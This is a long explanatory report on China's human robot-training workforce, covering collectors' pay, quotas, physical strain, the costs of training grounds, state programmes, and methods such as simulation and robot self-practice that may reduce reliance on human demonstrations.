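How this pay compares with the minimum wage therefore depends on which minimum applies. Xiaopan's 15 yuan an hour is just above Beijing's full-time minimum but little more than half the part-time one. Mifeng's basic rate, after the rent in the example above, is below both minimums, while its top rate is slightly above the part-time one. A platform may not have to pay either minimum if its collectors aren't legally employees.

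The monthly minimum wage in Guangzhou has been at least 2,500 yuan since March 2025. Li Zhe's starting pay of 100 yuan a day would come to 2,600 yuan a month if he worked 26 days. Shenzhen's minimum rose to 2,520 yuan that same month, so collectors there who make 6,000 to 7,000 yuan earn well over twice the minimum. Lin Yihan still finds it hard to save anything after rent and food unless the employer helps with those costs.

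Most of the 4,000 to 6,000 yuan range is below the average wage in urban private companies, which China's National Bureau of Statistics put at 69,476 yuan for 2024, or about 5,800 a month. In Beijing, the average across all urban employers was about 11,900 yuan a month that year, roughly twice what a collector at the sensor-glove site could make with full attendance.

But few collectors are choosing between this job and one with average pay. Li Zhe earns about as much as he did as a video editor. Zhengzheng, who operates robots in Beijing, took a pay cut when she left IT. Lin thinks the work pays slightly better than an ordinary factory job and offers a little more freedom.

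### Quotas and rejected work

Liu Jun, the former car-industry worker, had to produce 160 movement samples a day at the studio in Beijing. The fastest workers managed more than 260. If they worked eight-hour days, she had three minutes per sample, including the time to put the cups back, and the fastest workers had less than two. Sputnik Србија reported that she repeated chores such as washing dishes and wiping tables up to 200 times a day and found it very physically demanding. She compared the work to teaching a two-year-old, according to the Yemeni site Khabar Agency's *مدربو الروبوتات في الصين* (2026).

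Other companies set quotas in effective hours. Sun needed three a day, and 85 percent of his work had to pass the checks. The people with the highest monthly totals of effective hours received a bonus. He worried about the target at first but found it easier than expected once he knew the equipment. By the time he left, his company had shortened the two-day training course and expected newcomers to work like experienced staff on their first day.

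How hard it is to meet such a quota depends on the recording method. An executive at JD.com's technology arm said that a year earlier, eight hours of teleoperation had typically produced one usable hour. Chen Wenhai, the robot operator in Wuhan, now gets about three and a half. Xiaoran, who wears only a head camera, can finish her three or four effective hours in three to five hours of work and has the rest of the day free.

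Rejections can cancel a day's pay. Lao Ge, a former advertising specialist who trained in Nanjing in July, was credited with zero effective hours on his first day. His project had 17 rules, and breaking any of them voided the whole day's time. One rule banned taking something out and putting it back in the same action. He asked his group leader whether he could move a towel from one basket to another, and the leader said yes because the baskets were different. The checking system rejected it anyway. Lao Ge told 中国新闻周刊 that without proper feedback, workers could only find the limits by guessing.

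He calculated that someone with five effective hours a day would make 190 to 220 yuan or slightly more, but that as a beginner he would earn only 60 to 70 percent of that, or 120 to 140 yuan. At Sun's company, by contrast, some people's careless movements still passed the checks. A collector's income can therefore depend on which company checks the recordings as well as on how good they are.

### What the work does to the body

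Collectors most often complain about their hands, shoulders and necks. Lao Ge wore a phone on his head and one on each hand. The equipment weighed at least 1.5 kilograms, including the mounts and grippers. The springs in the grippers were so stiff that he had to keep squeezing hard. The area between his thumb and forefinger was sore and swollen after an hour, and his shoulders and lower back ached too after two.

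Tan Ning, who steers a robot's gripper in Qingdao, squeezes a controller thousands of times each day, and by the end her fingers are stiff and half-bent, Liu reported. In the project that lent the reporter gripper equipment, several mothers were wearing pain-relief plasters within days, and some people quit because their hands hurt too much.

Raised arms are tiring even when they hold very little. The load on the shoulder is a turning force:

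$$\tau=mgd$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared, and $d$ is the horizontal distance from the shoulder. An adult's arm might weigh 3.5 kilograms, with its centre of mass 30 centimetres from the shoulder when the arm points straight ahead. That gives 3.5 × 9.8 × 0.3 = 10.3 newton-metres. The grippers that Xiaoran used in an earlier job weighed 0.5 to 0.6 kilograms each. Held 60 centimetres from the shoulder, one adds about 3.2 newton-metres, nearly a third more. A VR controller weighs much less, so most of a teleoperator's effort goes into holding up their own arms. Letting the elbows rest close to the body would help more than a lighter controller.

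Head-mounted equipment strains the neck, especially if the weight sits in front of the face. Nuannuan, the collector in Shenzhen, said that after a day on her feet her neck felt as if it might break. Li Zhe's headset pressed on the frame of his glasses. The reporter who tried the sensor gloves in Beijing had to tighten her helmet until it hurt so that the camera wouldn't shake. Her hands were damp and wrinkled after about half an hour of recording. She also became reluctant to go to the toilet, because she and her partner would each lose nearly half an hour to taking off the equipment, putting it back on and adjusting it.

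VR headsets can also make people sick. The wearer sees movement that the inner ear doesn't detect, or sees movement slightly late, and the mismatch causes dizziness and nausea. One team leader told 钛媒体 that some of his staff had left because of it. Companies therefore ask applicants whether they can tolerate VR. 虎嗅网 reported that a member of one media team was asked this when he applied for a day's teleoperation work. Xiaoran also gets dizzy, but her head camera has no screen, so the weight or the tight strap is a more likely cause.

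The work is also repetitive and can be boring. Nuannuan, who has to work in silence, worried that she was becoming withdrawn. Zhengzheng can listen to music and chat with colleagues while she operates a robot, which makes the day easier.

### What studies have measured

In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (2022), Verena Biener and colleagues had sixteen people do their normal computer work in a VR headset for five eight-hour days and at an ordinary desk for another five. They reported about 35 percent more workload and 48 percent more eye strain in VR. Two other people dropped out on the first day with migraine, nausea or anxiety. Those who stayed seemed to get somewhat more used to the headset during the week.

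Robot trainers may have a harder time than Biener's participants, who sat typing in front of a virtual screen that stayed still. A teleoperator works with both arms raised, watching delayed video from cameras that may move with the robot. But companies turn away people who can't tolerate VR, and some trainers get regular breaks. The study gives good reason to expect eye strain and sickness on a full shift, but its percentages shouldn't be applied directly to trainers.

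The studies of robot operators are much shorter. A test like Aoki and Itadera's comparison of a VR controller with a 3D mouse can show which device is more tiring, but not the effects of using it every day for months.

The best evidence on hand strain comes from other jobs. In *Biomechanical risk factors for carpal tunnel syndrome*, Carisa Harris-Adamson and colleagues (2015) pooled data on 2,474 American workers followed for up to several years. Workers who spent more of their time gripping or pinching hard were about twice as likely to develop carpal tunnel syndrome. The total number of hand movements, hard or gentle, made no clear difference.

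This suggests Lao Ge's stiff springs are more worrying than the number of towels he folds. Tan's controller probably needs much less force, although recurring numbness is a reason to see a doctor. Neither case shows that the job has caused lasting harm, because the reports describe symptoms after a shift and don't include medical examinations.

### Breaks, rotation and lighter equipment

Some evidence suggests that extra breaks reduce physical strain. Traci Galinsky and colleagues (2000), in *A field study of supplementary rest breaks for data-entry operators*, gave 42 office workers an extra 20 minutes of rest a day, in five-minute breaks. The workers had less eye strain and less discomfort in several parts of the body, and entered as much data as before. But a 2019 Cochrane review of six trials of work breaks, with 373 workers in total, found only low-quality evidence and no clear effect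 on pain or fatigue.

Zhengzheng gets 15 minutes of rest in every hour, far more than the people in Galinsky's study did. Li Zhe used to get a break every two hours because his equipment's battery ran out. Then the company gave him a power bank, which ended those guaranteed breaks and let him record for more than four hours without stopping.

The evidence for rotating workers between tasks is weaker. In a randomised trial at a Brazilian textile factory, Maria Comper and colleagues (2017) found that rotation did not clearly reduce the working hours lost to muscle and joint problems. Rotation can only help if the next task uses different muscles, and folding towels and folding shirts with the same grippers use the same ones. At the Beijing site with the sensor gloves, four collectors took turns with each set of equipment, but the aim was to keep it in use day and night.

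The evidence for lighter equipment comes from mechanics and workers' experience rather than trials. Xiaoran left the job that used two grippers and a VR headset after less than three weeks because her body couldn't take it. Her current camera weighs about a quarter of a kilogram. She still gets dizzy and rests after every ten recordings, or every five if they are long, but finds the work much easier. Gao says several companies are developing lighter equipment. Given Harris-Adamson and colleagues' results, these companies should also fit softer springs to their grippers, which would cost very little.

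### Who leaves and who stays

Many people leave within weeks. Sun said that a lot of his colleagues, most of them under 30, quit after two weeks. He found the first two days so unpleasant that he never wanted to touch the equipment again. His body adapted after about a week, but he left after a month because the pay didn't make up for the repetition and strain. At the Beijing site, more than 40 people came to the first day of the trial. Four or five failed the hand check, and by the second day about half had gone.

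These accounts aren't enough to calculate a turnover rate, which would require a company to report how many of the people who started in a given month were still there three or six months later. Some trainers leave for reasons unrelated to strain, such as students returning to university and others finding the jobs they were waiting for. But interviews with current trainers probably make the work sound easier than it is, since the people who couldn't tolerate it have already left.

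Among those who stay, people who work at home are often the most positive. Guo, in Jiangsu, makes around 4,000 yuan a month for six hours a day. If she works 22 days a month, that is about 30 yuan an hour, twice what Sun earned. She can also look after her children. Gao Bo, a mother in her 50s in Shandong, films her housework for six hours a day while caring for her teenage son. "No one had paid me to cook and do laundry before," she told Rest of World. In a village in the same province, about 100 people, mostly women aged 30 to 45, record from 8 to 11 a.m. and 2 to 5 p.m., while their children are at school. They can't fit a full-time factory job into those hours.

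Some people also enjoy the work itself. Wang Yanan, the former delivery rider, told Hu that his tasks change from day to day, unlike those in his previous job collecting data for self-driving cars. Tan is proud when a robot learns something from her. Zhengzheng, who has operated robots for more than six months, knows the work can be dull, but she was delighted that some of the data was hers when her company showed a robot folding several towels in a row. She would like to move into marketing and train customers to use the robots. Kailin, the student in Shenzhen, spent his spare time watching engineers test robots and record why a grasp had failed. He thought that would be worth more to him than the 8,000 yuan a month.

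## How many people do the work and who pays for it

China appears to have no official count of its robot trainers. The government adopted the technician occupation only in September 2026, and it may not cover people who only record demonstrations. The number of jobs has almost certainly grown, since most training grounds opened within the past two years. These sites probably employ between 3,000 and 14,000 trainers. The number of people who record at home is much harder to estimate.

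### Vacancies, staff and cameras

The recruitment platform Zhaopin counted about five times as many job postings in China's humanoid robot industry from January to May 2025 as in the same months of 2024, an increase of 409 percent, Xinhua reported. Xinhua didn't give the number of postings in 2024. The count covers the whole industry, including engineers, and the period ended more than a year before the headlines of October 2026. The number of job seekers rose 396 percent, so there were about as many job seekers per posting as before.

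The Zhejiang centre where Jiang Zebin works has 184 technicians, and interns bring the total to more than 200. The Shijingshan centre in Beijing, which *Domestic reboot* (Hou, 2026) describes as the largest of its kind in China, has nearly 200 trainers. A centre in Wuhan has only 40, with an average age of just over 20, according to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). They produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, or about 500 each. If each piece is one recording and a trainer produces three and a half hours of usable recordings a day, as Chen Wenhai does in the same city, the average recording lasts about 25 seconds.

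China had just over 70 open training grounds in mid-2026. If they all had 40 trainers, like the centre in Wuhan, the total would be about 2,800. If they all had 200, like Shijingshan, it would be about 14,000, but few sites are likely to be that large.

A second estimate of the number of trainers is based on the amount of data they produce. CAICT, the government research institute that studied training grounds, expects the open sites to produce roughly ten million hours of data in 2026. A trainer who records three and a half usable hours a day produces 875 hours in 250 working days, so ten million hours would take about 11,400 trainers. The real number could be lower if the sites produce less than forecast or if some of the hours come from people recording without robots.

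Companies tend to publish numbers of devices or downloads for home collectors, rather than numbers of people. Mifeng had made 20,000 sets of recording equipment by the end of August and collected more than a million hours of data, 易 reported. That averages only about 50 hours per set, or a little over eight days of recording at six hours a day. Many of the sets were probably new, and several people can share one, so it is hard to estimate the number of collectors from the number of sets. The American company Figure reported 1.26 million downloads of its recording app across 112 countries, but many of those people may never have filmed anything. JD.com's figure of 600,000 participants is a target.

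The largest number in the coverage is a shortage of about a million skilled people across embodied AI, which 窦 attributes to an unnamed survey. Chinese companies expect to sell about 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, so the shortage would be 20 people for every humanoid sold. Embodied AI includes other kinds of robot too, but the figure still doesn't mean there are a million vacancies for trainers.

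### Who owns the training grounds

At the end of June 2026, more than 70 training grounds were open and another 46 were planned or under construction, according to CAICT's report. The Economist's *China is spending big*, published in August, gives lower figures of 53 and 34 from the consulting firm Interact Analysis. The figures may differ because the two organisations define training grounds differently. Xinhua also reported more than 70, but it took the number from CAICT.

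About four-fifths of the sites have state backing, according to The Economist. In Fangchenggang, the city's investment group built a site with the robot maker UBTech. In Qingdao, the civil affairs bureau leads a centre for robots that care for elderly people. Elsewhere, a local government may provide only land or a subsidy. Some companies build sites for their own use, as AgiBot did in Shanghai, or for their own industry. In Shenzhen, a cleaning company's subsidiary worked with AgiBot to set up a site where robots practise picking up litter and wiping washbasins.

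Local governments have reasons to build training grounds even if the data earns little. Many buy humanoids from robot companies and sell the data back to them, which supports demand for robots made in their area. According to CAICT, officials also hope to attract robot testing and data businesses. Sites have spread to smaller cities, where rent is cheaper and there are plenty of factories and warehouses to copy. One small city in Zhejiang already has six sites.

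The Economist reports that up to 70 percent of the humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026, or around 13,000 machines, may have gone to training centres. Split among 70 sites, that would be about 185 robots each in six months, but CAICT says most sites have around a hundred in total. The true share may well be lower, unless thousands of robots went to sites that hadn't opened yet. Either way, rising humanoid sales are weak evidence that factories and shops want the robots, because training centres buy so many of them.

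### What a site costs

The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan cost 200 million yuan and covers up to 12,000 square metres, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). CAICT says a site of several thousand square metres or more usually costs between tens of millions of yuan and a little over 100 million. The robots are the largest expense. A hundred humanoids at several hundred thousand yuan each cost tens of millions, while mock kitchens and production lines cost from one million to more than ten million.

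CAICT estimates that running a site can cost several million yuan a year, including staff. This looks too low for a large site, since 200 trainers earning 5,000 yuan a month would cost 12 million yuan a year in wages alone.

An hour of usable teleoperation data costs about 275 yuan at a large recording site, according to IT Juzi, a data company cited by CAICT. At a small site it can cost several thousand. Corey Chan of the bank HSBC gave The Economist an estimate of 500 to 700 yuan. The cost is high partly because a robot in Wuhan produces only about three useful hours of data in an eight-hour day.

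By a rough calculation, a trainer who earns 5,000 yuan a month, works 22 days and produces three and a half usable hours of data a day costs 65 yuan per usable hour. A robot that costs 300,000 yuan and produces 750 usable hours a year for three years adds 133 yuan. Together they account for 198 of the 275 yuan, not counting the building, the mock rooms and the people who check the data. At these prices, doubling the trainer's pay would raise the cost of an hour by less than a quarter.

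To cover its costs from data sales, a site has to sell at least this share of its usable hours:

$$s=\frac{c}{p}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a usable hour and $p$ is its selling price. If an hour costs 275 yuan and sells for 500, the site has to sell 55 percent of its output. If it costs 600 and sells for 750, the site has to sell 80 percent.

CAICT gives the example of a site that costs 50 million yuan to build and produces 100,000 hours of data a year. Even if it sold every hour, it would need more than three years to recover the investment from data alone. This implies that it earns less than 167 yuan an hour after running costs (50 million yuan divided by 300,000 hours). Robots and recording methods may change a lot in three years, so the site might have to replace some of its equipment before it recovers the investment.

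### Are the sites fully used?

CAICT doesn't give a national utilisation rate. It says most sites are less than a year old and still increasing their output, and it lists limited actual production among the industry's problems.

A site with 40 robots in Cixi, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang, can produce more than 30,000 hours of data a year, according to Xinhua's *In pics* (2026). That is about 750 hours per robot, or three hours a day for 250 days. A robot in Wuhan produces about as much on a working day, so the claim is believable if all 40 robots have an operator every day. However, the figure is the site's capacity rather than its recorded output, and the site opened only in May.

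The Economist reported that up to 100 robots train at the Hubei centre in Wuhan. If this is the centre with 40 trainers, they can remotely control at most 40 robots at once, one each. Some of the others may be waiting for repairs or running trained policies on their own, and agency workers might operate some. Still, a site can evidently buy robots faster than it hires people to run them.

It is also unclear how much of the data is sold. The main customers are China's leading robot and AI model companies, followed by universities and research institutes. In 2025, AI companies approached China Xiong'an Group, a state-owned developer, about buying datasets that totalled tens of millions of hours, according to *Out of the robot classroom*. This suggests strong interest, but it doesn't show that the companies bought any data. CAICT suggests that new sites bring in extra money from subsidies, study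 tours and robot performances while they build up their data business. A site in Sichuan already supplies robot guides to a natural history museum in Chengdu and an ice festival in Harbin.

### The June 2026 programme

Public support goes beyond individual sites. CAICT counted more than 40 local policy documents on the subject between 2024 and June 2026. China Electronics News (2026) reported that Shanghai's plan, for example, includes public platforms for computing, training grounds, pilot testing, investment and leasing. A national pilot base in Hangzhou has more than 140 robots and over 40 mock workplaces.

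In June 2026 the government started a programme to train robots in real workplaces. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs it with SASAC, the body that supervises companies owned by the central government. The programme covers factories, warehouses, restaurants, hospitals and emergency work. Each project brings together the organisation that will use the robot, the robot maker, its suppliers and a research institute. An engineer at the robot maker EngineAI explained the reason in *开启中国机器人的“作业模式”* (2026), an article in the overseas edition of People's Daily. He said that robot makers hadn't understood the workplaces and the people who worked there hadn't understood the technology.

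Xinhua reported three targets for the end of 2026:

- robots finish testing and start routine work in a group of representative workplaces
- the programme identifies more than 100 high-value uses
- the industry becomes able to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand

The last target refers to the capacity to deploy robots on that scale, so the government could declare success without ten thousand robots at work.

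Each province-level region also has to choose at least 20 priority uses, according to Xinhua. Mainland China has 31 such regions, so the ministries could pick the best 100 from at least 620 uses. Applicants state on the programme's planning form how many robots they will deploy by November 2026, and the form's sample entry, the battery-testing job, lists ten. If all 620 uses had ten robots each, the total would be 6,200. Reaching ten thousand would therefore take larger projects or many repeats of the successful ones. The form also has applicants state whether they will repeat a project elsewhere in their organisation, in their industry or in other industries.

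Provincial industry departments and the centrally owned companies are supposed to provide much of the money, through special funds and awards. The ministries promise to favour successful regions and companies when they choose projects and set standards. Neither Xinhua nor the People's Daily article gives a total budget. The notice also encourages robot makers to lease their robots or charge for the work the robots do, so that small factories don't have to buy them.

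China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* argues that the quotas and the requirement to copy successful projects make this a state-led expansion, unlike earlier demonstration programmes. That seems right as a description of the plan, but it is unclear whether the plan works. In late November, 窦 still described the ten-thousand target as a goal and gave no figure for progress.

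The programme probably helps technicians more than collectors. Technicians have to install a robot on a working production line, find out why it drops parts, and retrain it without holding up the factory. Collectors record the same grasp a thousand times, which is easier to do at a training ground.

### From the robot maker to the collector

A robot maker that wants recordings of people at work usually hires a data company. The data company finds factories or homes, recruits people to record, hands out cameras, and cleans and labels the video. It may also pass the order to smaller firms and labour agencies, each of which takes a share of the money before the people recording are paid.

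According to 易, data recorded without a robot sells for about 100 to 300 yuan an hour, and teleoperation data for 500 to 1,000. CAICT gives similar prices. The cheaper data includes recordings from handheld grippers and head cameras.

| One hour of data | Teleoperation | Head camera or handheld gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price, according to 易 | 500–1,000 yuan | 100–300 yuan |
| Selling price, according to CAICT | Several hundred to over 1,000 yuan | About 100 yuan for simple recordings |
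| Paid to the person recording | About 65 yuan, if the monthly wage is 5,000 yuan | 10–45 yuan |
| Equipment | A robot costing up to several hundred thousand yuan, plus controls | A set costing tens of thousands of yuan |

A company that pays a collector 20 yuan an hour and sells the data for 200 has to cover equipment, finding places to film, managing people, and processing the video out of the remaining 180. It also loses money on rejected work. 易 points out that the industry separately counts the hours people record, the hours the platform approves, and the hours the customer finally accepts. The platform may pay a collector for an hour that the customer later rejects.

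The collector's share of the final price is therefore

$$\text{share}=\frac{r}{a\,p}$$

where $r$ is the pay per approved hour, $a$ is the share of approved hours that the customer accepts, and $p$ is the selling price. Suppose customers accept 80 percent. A collector who gets 20 yuan for video that sells at 150 receives 20 ÷ (0.8 × 150), or 17 percent of the revenue. At 45 yuan an hour and a selling price of 100, the share is 56 percent, and the company may have trouble covering its other costs. Without knowing the pay and the price for the same batch of video, it is impossible to tell which case is closer to the truth.

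The sewing-machine operator's extra 10 yuan isn't directly comparable, because her factory already pays her to sew.

Profits in the middle of the chain are uncertain too. One data company, which sells equipment and software as well as recordings, told 易 that it broke even in 2025 but gave no details. A manager at another firm said the recording business was easy to enter and hard to defend, because the advantage goes to whoever can organise the most people at the lowest cost. Orders seem to be getting bigger, though. Noitom, a motion-capture company, said individual customers' orders were moving from tens of thousands of hours towards a million.

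Robot makers have a strong reason to buy data recorded without a robot, which is cheaper. The Economist cites an estimate that a robot would need 100 million hours of training to do a wide range of daily tasks. At HSBC's figure of 500 to 700 yuan an hour, that much teleoperation would cost 50 to 70 billion yuan. Recording the same number of hours without a robot would cost 10 to 30 billion yuan at current prices, although each hour is less useful for training.

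The estimate of 100 million hours is very uncertain. CAICT cites another calculation in which 21,200 robots each record two useful hours a day for 300 days. That comes to 12.7 million hours, about an eighth as much. Both estimates depend on guesses about how large the robot's model must be or how quickly it learns.

### Sharing sites and repeating the same tasks

A start-up that needs a robot to work in a pharmacy can rent time in a shared mock pharmacy instead of building its own. Zhang Haiwei, who founded a robot company in Hangzhou, told Xinhua that companies used to spend tens of millions of yuan on training data for a single use. They can now find data, computing power and test sites in one place at the city's national pilot base. Guangdong's provincial training ground also introduces robot makers to hospitals and manufacturers that might use their machines.

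Many sites record the same things. Among those that cover several industries, 44 percent have the same combination of factory, home and shop scenes. CAICT found that household recordings concentrate on folding clothes and towels and tidying tables, often with only a few kinds of table. Few sites record longer jobs, such as pulling tangled wet clothes out of a washing machine and hanging them up. Several companies that run or supply training grounds, including AgiBot and Mifeng, helped prepare CAICT's report, so its criticism deserves some weight.

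Incompatible data makes the duplication worse, because a developer can't simply combine recordings from different robots and sites. Ten million hours spread over 70 sites may therefore be much less useful to any one developer than one would expect from the total. The new dataset standard may help, but companies also have commercial reasons not to share. According to CAICT, nearly every robotics start-up has its own data facility and treats its recording methods as a trade secret.

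Buyers often can't check the quality of a dataset before paying, and ownership can be unclear when one organisation provides the building, another the robot and a third the staff. Data exchanges may partly solve these problems. The first sale of an embodied AI dataset on a Chinese data exchange took place in Jiangsu in early 2026, and in April JD.com opened a trading platform that lists how each dataset was made and what the buyer may do with it.

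CAICT expects that some training grounds won't cover their costs and will narrow their business to one service, such as testing robots or supplying recording tools. Wang Maolin, who co-founded a robotics platform in Shenzhen, wants sites to sell "training-as-a-service", in which a customer pays the site both to record the data and to train the robot. This would give technicians more to do and make a site less dependent on the price of an hour of recorded demonstrations.

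### Market forecasts and falling prices

On 28 October 2026, the brokerage Zheshang Securities forecast in its middle scenario that the market for embodied AI data collection would grow from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 19.3 billion in 2027, then roughly double each year to reach 174.1 billion in 2030. First-person recordings would make up 102.8 billion of the 2030 total. 易 notes that there are no authoritative figures even for how much first-person data companies buy today.

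The forecast for 2026 is hard to reconcile with the expected output of the training grounds. At 500 yuan an hour, 2.1 billion yuan would buy 4.2 million hours of teleoperation data, less than half of the roughly ten million hours that CAICT expects. Companies use some of their own recordings without selling them, which could explain part of the gap. The sites may also produce less than planned or fail to sell much of their data.

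At 100 yuan an hour, the 102.8 billion yuan forecast for 2030 would pay for just over a billion hours of first-person recordings. Someone who records six effective hours a day for 250 days a year produces 1,500 hours, so the work would take about 685,000 full-time collectors. Few people had heard of the job in 2024, and growth on this scale depends on robot makers finding enough paying customers of their own.

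The same forecast assumes that prices will fall. 易 expects this to happen first with ordinary housework and simple grasps, which almost anyone can record, while rare tasks and recordings with precise movement or touch data may become more valuable. If the price of ordinary video fell to 50 yuan an hour, Mifeng's basic rate of 20 yuan would take up 40 percent of it, before the cost of cameras and labeling. The company would then have to cut the rate, automate more of the checking, or ask its collectors to record harder tasks.

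## Whether robots will go on needing human trainers

Robots would have to keep learning mainly from people for the market to employ 685,000 full-time collectors in 2030. Simulation, computer-generated recordings and robots that practise on their own could all reduce the need for collectors. But in the best results of 2025 and 2026, people still recorded the first demonstrations. When the robots practised, people also judged their attempts and put the objects back.

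### Practising in a digital copy

Peng Yun, 28, has a company in Shanghai that scans real homes, supermarkets and factories and rebuilds them at full size in a simulation. His team of about 35 people uses consumer-grade 3D cameras. A virtual robot can then learn where the fridge is and where cups usually stand, and fail as often as necessary without breaking anything. As Lin explained, invented virtual rooms can differ from real ones, and Peng is trying to reduce that difference by copying real places.

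A scan records the shape of a kitchen much better than how the things in it behave. It doesn't show how stiff a cupboard door is or how a wet towel hangs, so somebody has to measure or estimate these properties. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argued that simulated data alone can't prepare a robot for the complexity of the physical world.

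Simulation works better for tasks that involve little physical contact. Jiang Lei, a digital twin engineer, builds virtual copies of factories in which simulated inspection robots test their routes and check whether their cameras can read the instruments. Technicians used to do all of this work on site, mapping the surroundings, planning the route and locating each inspection point. Jiang told Xinhua that testing in simulation first could cut the time on site from two or three weeks to two or three days. That would save time for technicians rather than data collectors, and some of the work would move to people who can build 3D models.

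### Making new recordings from old ones

Developers can also use software to turn one demonstration into many. Ajay Mandlekar, who led the robomimic study, and his colleagues described a method in *MimicGen* (2023). Suppose a trainer has recorded a gripper picking up a cup. For a cup in a new position, the software calculates

$$T'_{\text{gripper}}=T'_{\text{cup}}\,\left(T_{\text{cup}}\right)^{-1}\,T_{\text{gripper}}$$

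Each $T$ is a position and orientation, and the dash marks the new scene. If the gripper was 5 centimetres to the right of the cup in the recording, it will be 5 centimetres to the right of the cup in the new scene too. The software tries the new path in simulation and keeps it only if the robot succeeds. The team turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000.

In 2025, NVIDIA used this kind of method to generate 780,000 trajectories in 11 hours, the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations. A teleoperator who records three and a half usable hours a day would need more than seven years to produce that much. The company reported that its GR00T N1 model performed 40 percent better when trained on real and generated data together than on real data alone.

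These copies vary the position of the cup but don't teach the robot a new skill. *DreamGen* (Jang and colleagues, 2025) went further by generating videos of a robot doing things that nobody had demonstrated, then estimating the robot's movements from the videos. A humanoid learned 22 new behaviours this way, although its trainers had only recorded it picking things up and putting them down, all in one setting. It succeeded in a little over 40 percent of attempts in familiar surroundings and under 30 percent in new ones. These rates are remarkable for skills that no human had demonstrated, but much too low for paid work.

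### Letting the robot practise

A robot that only imitates can't be expected to do much better than its trainers. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead attempts the task itself, receives a score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to good outcomes. It is hard to work out which of the thousands of movements in a five-minute attempt made it succeed or fail.

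Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a second model to estimate how many time steps remain until the robot finishes. They then used it to judge each stretch of movement. Leaving out the special penalty for a failed attempt, the calculation is

$$A=V_{\text{after}}-V_{\text{before}}-N$$

where $V$ is minus the estimated number of steps remaining and $N$ is the number of steps in the stretch. Suppose a robot making espresso is 200 steps from the end. If it is 120 steps from the end after 50 more steps, $A$ is −120 + 200 − 50 = 30, so it has saved 30 steps. If it fumbles the coffee filter and now needs 260 steps, $A$ is −260 + 200 − 50 = −110.

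During training, the policy receives each movement with a label, which is "positive" if the movement's $A$ is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. When the robot works, its operators ask for positive movements. The company's later model, π0.7, uses quality labels for a similar purpose.

With this method, robots more than doubled the number of espressos they made per hour and roughly halved their failures. They improved by similar amounts at folding different kinds of laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, which it often got wrong at first. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time without any corrections or new demonstrations during training.

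Other tasks needed more help. Assembling cardboard boxes took two rounds of training, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections from an expert. If those 360 attempts lasted ten minutes each, the experts spent 60 hours per round watching. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people also had to judge the results and reset the scene.

Corrections also have limits, as Physical Intelligence explained, because the person has to notice the right moment to step in and then do the movement well. Corrections work for obvious mistakes, but the robot has to practise on its own to become fast and consistent. In *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the company applied the idea of robots practising on their own to very precise movements, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

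Chinese researchers have since extended the practice to many robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 AgiBot robots practise eight tasks for four hours, with people stepping in when necessary. This gave about 60 hours of robot experience. The robots' shared policy scored an average of 0.95 out of 1. On the four longest tasks, such as brewing tea and packing shoes, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations, though scores on long tasks include partial credit.

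In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues removed the corrections from the last stage of training. When a robot fails, their software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the attempt ended. It then searches all the robots' successful attempts for similar-looking moments, and trains the policy more often on what those robots did next. For example, a robot that misses a socket can learn from what another robot did to find it.

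| Task | Robots practising | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not been used in the practice. The trained policies succeeded 97 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for six human teleoperators doing the same tasks with the same kind of robot. Another thousand ordinary demonstrations would probably add little for these tasks, because the robot is already more reliable than the people who would record them.

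But people's work accounts for most of the final result. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded 36 percent of the time on average, and human corrections raised this to 81 percent before the robots began to practise alone. With only eight robots, practising alone made the policy worse at two of the tasks, possibly because a small group doesn't collect enough varied successes. A start-up with a handful of robots may therefore still need teleoperators.

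People also labelled every attempt as a success or failure and reset the objects. Packing a phone box takes two to three minutes. If it takes two and a half, and a person needs 30 seconds to label the attempt and empty the box, one person can look after six robots. At that rate, 96 robots would need 16 people, instead of the 96 needed to operate them all at once. Some would also have to handle breakdowns, since the researchers recorded a local fault every 22 minutes on average.

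### How much paid work the robots do

Robots have started to earn money, but mostly in narrow jobs. Four of the first 30 robots at the Hangzhou school have graduated, and they give tours, inspect a workshop or play the piano. These jobs provide little evidence that robots can use the grasping and folding skills that collectors spend their days recording.

Sorting parcels is a better test. By late May, the Beijing start-up Robot Era had put hundreds of robots into logistics centres across China, where they reportedly worked at 90 percent of the efficiency of human sorters, according to The World of Chinese's *Exit Stage Left* (2026). In a livestream the same month, the American company Figure showed a robot handling nearly 250,000 parcels in 200 hours, about one every three seconds. A robot can replace a person even if it is slower, because it can work longer hours. At 90 percent of human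 efficiency, a robot that runs for 20 hours a day does as much work as 2.25 people on eight-hour shifts.

Shops also use robots such as Galbot's G1, which serves customers in unstaffed pods at places such as Beijing's Summer Palace, where the company expects each pod to serve more than 1,000 visitors a day. At a FamilyMart in Beijing, the G1 can take drinks from a fridge but struggles to hold a bag of crisps.

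American customers of Physical Intelligence use its models to pack online orders and fold laundry. Physical Intelligence (2026) reported that a packing robot worked with 96.4 percent autonomy during one full shift at a warehouse. Staff at its partner company, Ultra, help the robot remotely when it gets stuck, and the company uses these interventions to train the next model. At the laundry company Weave, adding Weave's own data to the general training halved interventions per load.

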